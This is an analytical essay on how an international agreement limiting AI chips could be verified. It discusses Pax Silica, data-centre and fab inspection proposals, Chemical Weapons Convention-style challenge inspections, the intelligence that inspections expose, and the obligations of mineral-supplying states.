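Governments have begun to cooperate on the same supply chain through Pax Silica, a US-led partnership. US official Jacob Helberg launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries as members, plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes that critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused.

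Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence", the American government's current term. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies, including materials, components and the means of producing them, as well as infrastructure such as ports and power supplies. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the five proposed include one on supply-chain cooperation and another on "supply chain security hubs".

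Neither this text nor the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* contains an inspection clause. The signatories don't have to report their factories, keep records of their chips or admit inspectors.

The partnership could still help a verifier by pooling suppliers' records. Its ten signatories include South Korea and Japan, home to most of the leading makers of HBM, photoresist and mask blanks. They do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, so the records of TSMC and ASML would have to come through another arrangement. China is also outside the partnership. When reporters asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry's Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The pooled records would give one side useful intelligence about the other, but would not amount to mutual verification.

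End-use checks, supplier audits and Pax Silica therefore all lack a right to enter an undeclared site.

### Four proposals, from the fab to the data centre

Researchers have proposed stronger rights, mostly over data centres. Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. Five need little or no help from the state under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need that state's consent. The last two rely on the chips to report their location or use.

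*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Like the jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, these layers mainly show what known chips are doing, so both designs would need a chip count from another source.

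The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reaches furthest up the supply chain. It is also much more drastic than an arms-control deal between rivals who mean to keep building. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². All but the smallest clusters would have to be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The United States and China would lead the governing council, and each could also do its own verification.

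A version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book calling for such a ban, includes an article on chip production. The article's notes suggest monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication, and every later step from packaging to server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. This covers most of what an audit needs, but inspectors would also have to count immersion lithography machines like SMIC's.

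In the same notes, sales of chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. A chip is useful for a few years, but a state that joined the treaty, built fabs and then withdrew could keep making chips for many more.

States that stayed out could not buy chips or equipment from members. The notes also raise the possibility of stopping them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. If monitoring production or preventing smuggling proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban the production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that they had switched to other products or closed. The ban would simplify inspections at declared fabs, because any new AI die would be a violation, but it would not help inspectors find hidden fabs.

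Only Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty, so the last two columns of the table are inferred from the methods for the other three proposals.

| Proposal | Sites covered before the data centre | Access | States outside | If monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Chip factories | Visits with the state's consent | Satellites, customs data and informants still work | Other methods may catch what one misses |
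| Baker, Kulp and colleagues | Few or none | Devices on chips, and contact with staff | Out of reach, apart from imported chips and informants | The remaining layers still work |
| Harack and colleagues | Few or none | Calculations in a jointly trusted data centre | Out of reach | Each side falls back on its own intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | HBM, logic dies, packaging, testing, server assembly, EUV machines | Continuing monitoring and challenge inspections | No chips or equipment, and possibly sanctions or disruption of dangerous projects | A ban on making AI chips |

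Taiwan is a problem for all four, because a deal between the United States and China cannot by itself give inspectors access to TSMC's fabs there. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency applies nuclear safeguards there under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would let inspectors into the fabs without requiring China to recognise Taiwan as a state.

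### The right to inspect anywhere

Challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that Scher and colleagues include, would give inspectors access to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest version on paper. Any member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is weaker because inspectors at unlisted places start by taking environmental samples.

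The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It may then negotiate over the boundary of the site, but must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to more.

Managed access is the rules for protecting secrets during the visit. The owner may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a banned chemical is present. Inspectors can choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If the owner keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing forbidden is inside.

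Suppose inspectors suspect that a power electronics factory is making AI dies. It has 40 production bays, and three contain undeclared lithography machines. The owner covers every screen and process label but leaves the serial plates visible. If the inspectors choose ten bays at random, they have a 59 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the machines. Choosing 20 raises the chance to 88 per cent. In either case, they learn nothing about recipes. Tracing the pipes, as inspectors would in a declared fab, would improve the odds.

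The convention's timetable would work better for lithography machines than for chips. A delay of four and a half days leaves very little time to dismantle a machine and get it past inspectors at the gate. Dies are small enough to carry out in a pocket, and the convention doesn't let inspectors search people as they leave. A chip treaty would need a shorter delay or a right to search staff, and governments would probably find the shorter delay easier to accept.

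As of 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention was known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the convention has been in force since 1997 and governments have accused one another of violating it. The threat of a visit may have deterred some cheating, but members may also have held back because requests carry risks. A request is a public accusation, it may reveal what an intelligence agency knows, and the accused state can retaliate with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, that helps the accused state, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived.

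All of these reasons would apply between the United States and China. States may be as reluctant to accuse each other over chips as over chemicals, so the verifier should not depend on inspections that require an accusation as its only way into undeclared sites. Negotiators could instead give each side a fixed number of visits a year that require no stated suspicion.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

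In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on how many on-site inspections a year to allow under a ban on all nuclear tests. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. They never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

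An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, argues from this episode that verifying limits on AI could run into the same difficulty. As with checks inside a fab, access that gives one state more assurance also exposes more of the other's secrets. If the inspected state restricts access to protect them, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more access. Better AI makes the problem worse, because the software that helps a verifier spot a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking compliance reports, and the verifier can keep those reports until it has better software.

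The article is about data centres, where the same chips may serve commercial products and military programmes. Much of a fab's secret knowledge is commercial, and counting HBM stacks does not reveal what an army is doing with AI. Upstream inspections should therefore provide more assurance per military secret exposed than data centre inspections do.

An honest register of the machines at SMIC would show American officials which foreign tools the company still depends on and which Chinese tools it has got working. SMIC's true yields would show how well it was coping with export controls. BIS could use both to choose its next restrictions. Unless the agreement also limited those controls, China would have good reason to refuse inspectors access to this information, even if it had no hidden fab.

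Limited-output instruments are one answer. The sealed device suggested earlier for fabs would report the number of unaccounted dies, but it could reveal less by reporting only whether that number exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 5,000. The threshold has to stay fixed because a verifier who could change it could find the number by repeatedly halving the range. Six readings would be enough to identify one value among 64.

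War on the Rocks proposes a broader standard called "filterability". The compliance result should be separable from the other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they see by accident. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable against a determined state. A serial plate on an otherwise covered machine comes close to meeting the standard, but network traffic from a data centre does not.

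Quotas on visits are another way to limit the exposure. Suppose a country has 60 plants that could conceal a fab, and one of them does. With no leads, three visits a year give a 5 per cent chance of finding it in the first year, and seven give 12 per cent. After five years without repeat visits, the chances are 25 and 58 per cent. Good intelligence matters more than the difference between three visits and seven, the two positions in 1963. If intelligence narrowed the search to ten plants and was right 80 per cent of the time, three visits would have a 24 per cent chance of finding the fab in the first year, twice that of seven visits without leads.

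Under a quota, a state can relax once the other side has used up its visits. Negotiators could let unused visits carry over, or allow extra ones when a material balance fails to close.

Reciprocal visits discourage each side from abusing its access, because if American inspectors did so in Shenzhen, Chinese inspectors could do the same in Arizona. But China has its own fabs and toolmakers at home, while the United States relies heavily on fabs in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands. If only American sites were open, China would see just a small part of the US supply chain. For China to see the rest, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to admit Chinese inspectors, or international ones whom China trusted.

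The two governments are a long way from admitting inspectors to fabs. VOA reported in mid-November 2026 that a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was still not working. Sending notices requires much less trust than allowing inspections.

### States with ore but no chips

A state that mines or refines minerals but makes no AI chips would have very little to declare, since ore records don't help count chips. Mineral due diligence laws serve other purposes and can continue separately. Adding mines to a chip treaty would only impose costs on countries such as Congo and expose details of their trade.

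Such a state would still have to accept some inspection, because a hidden data centre could be built anywhere with enough power, and in principle so could a hidden fab. A treaty would at least have to give inspectors access to the state's customs records for chips and chipmaking machines, and the right to make challenge inspections on its territory.

It is less clear what a mining state would get in return for accepting inspections. Under the terms at If Anyone Builds It, only members could buy AI chips, which matters to governments planning data centres but hardly to others. Scher and colleagues would also offer security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions where incentives fail. The governing council would start with only the United States and China as members, so a mining state would be inspected under rules it had no vote on, though the council could later admit other states.

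A country that supplies minerals has some bargaining power. The founding Pax Silica text lists minerals refining and processing among the areas for partnership, so the United States and its partners are already looking for suppliers. The country's government could ask for chips, investment or a seat on the council in exchange for joining. China's gallium controls show how much power a supplier can have, but few states dominate a mineral so completely.

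The IAEA lets states with little or no nuclear material sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection. The IAEA tightened the terms in 2005 because the original version made it hard to check whether a state still qualified. A chip treaty could offer similar terms to states with few AI chips, and end them automatically once a state imported a lithography machine or more than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia, which refines other countries' rare earths, would probably not qualify, because it also has many AI chips in its data centres.
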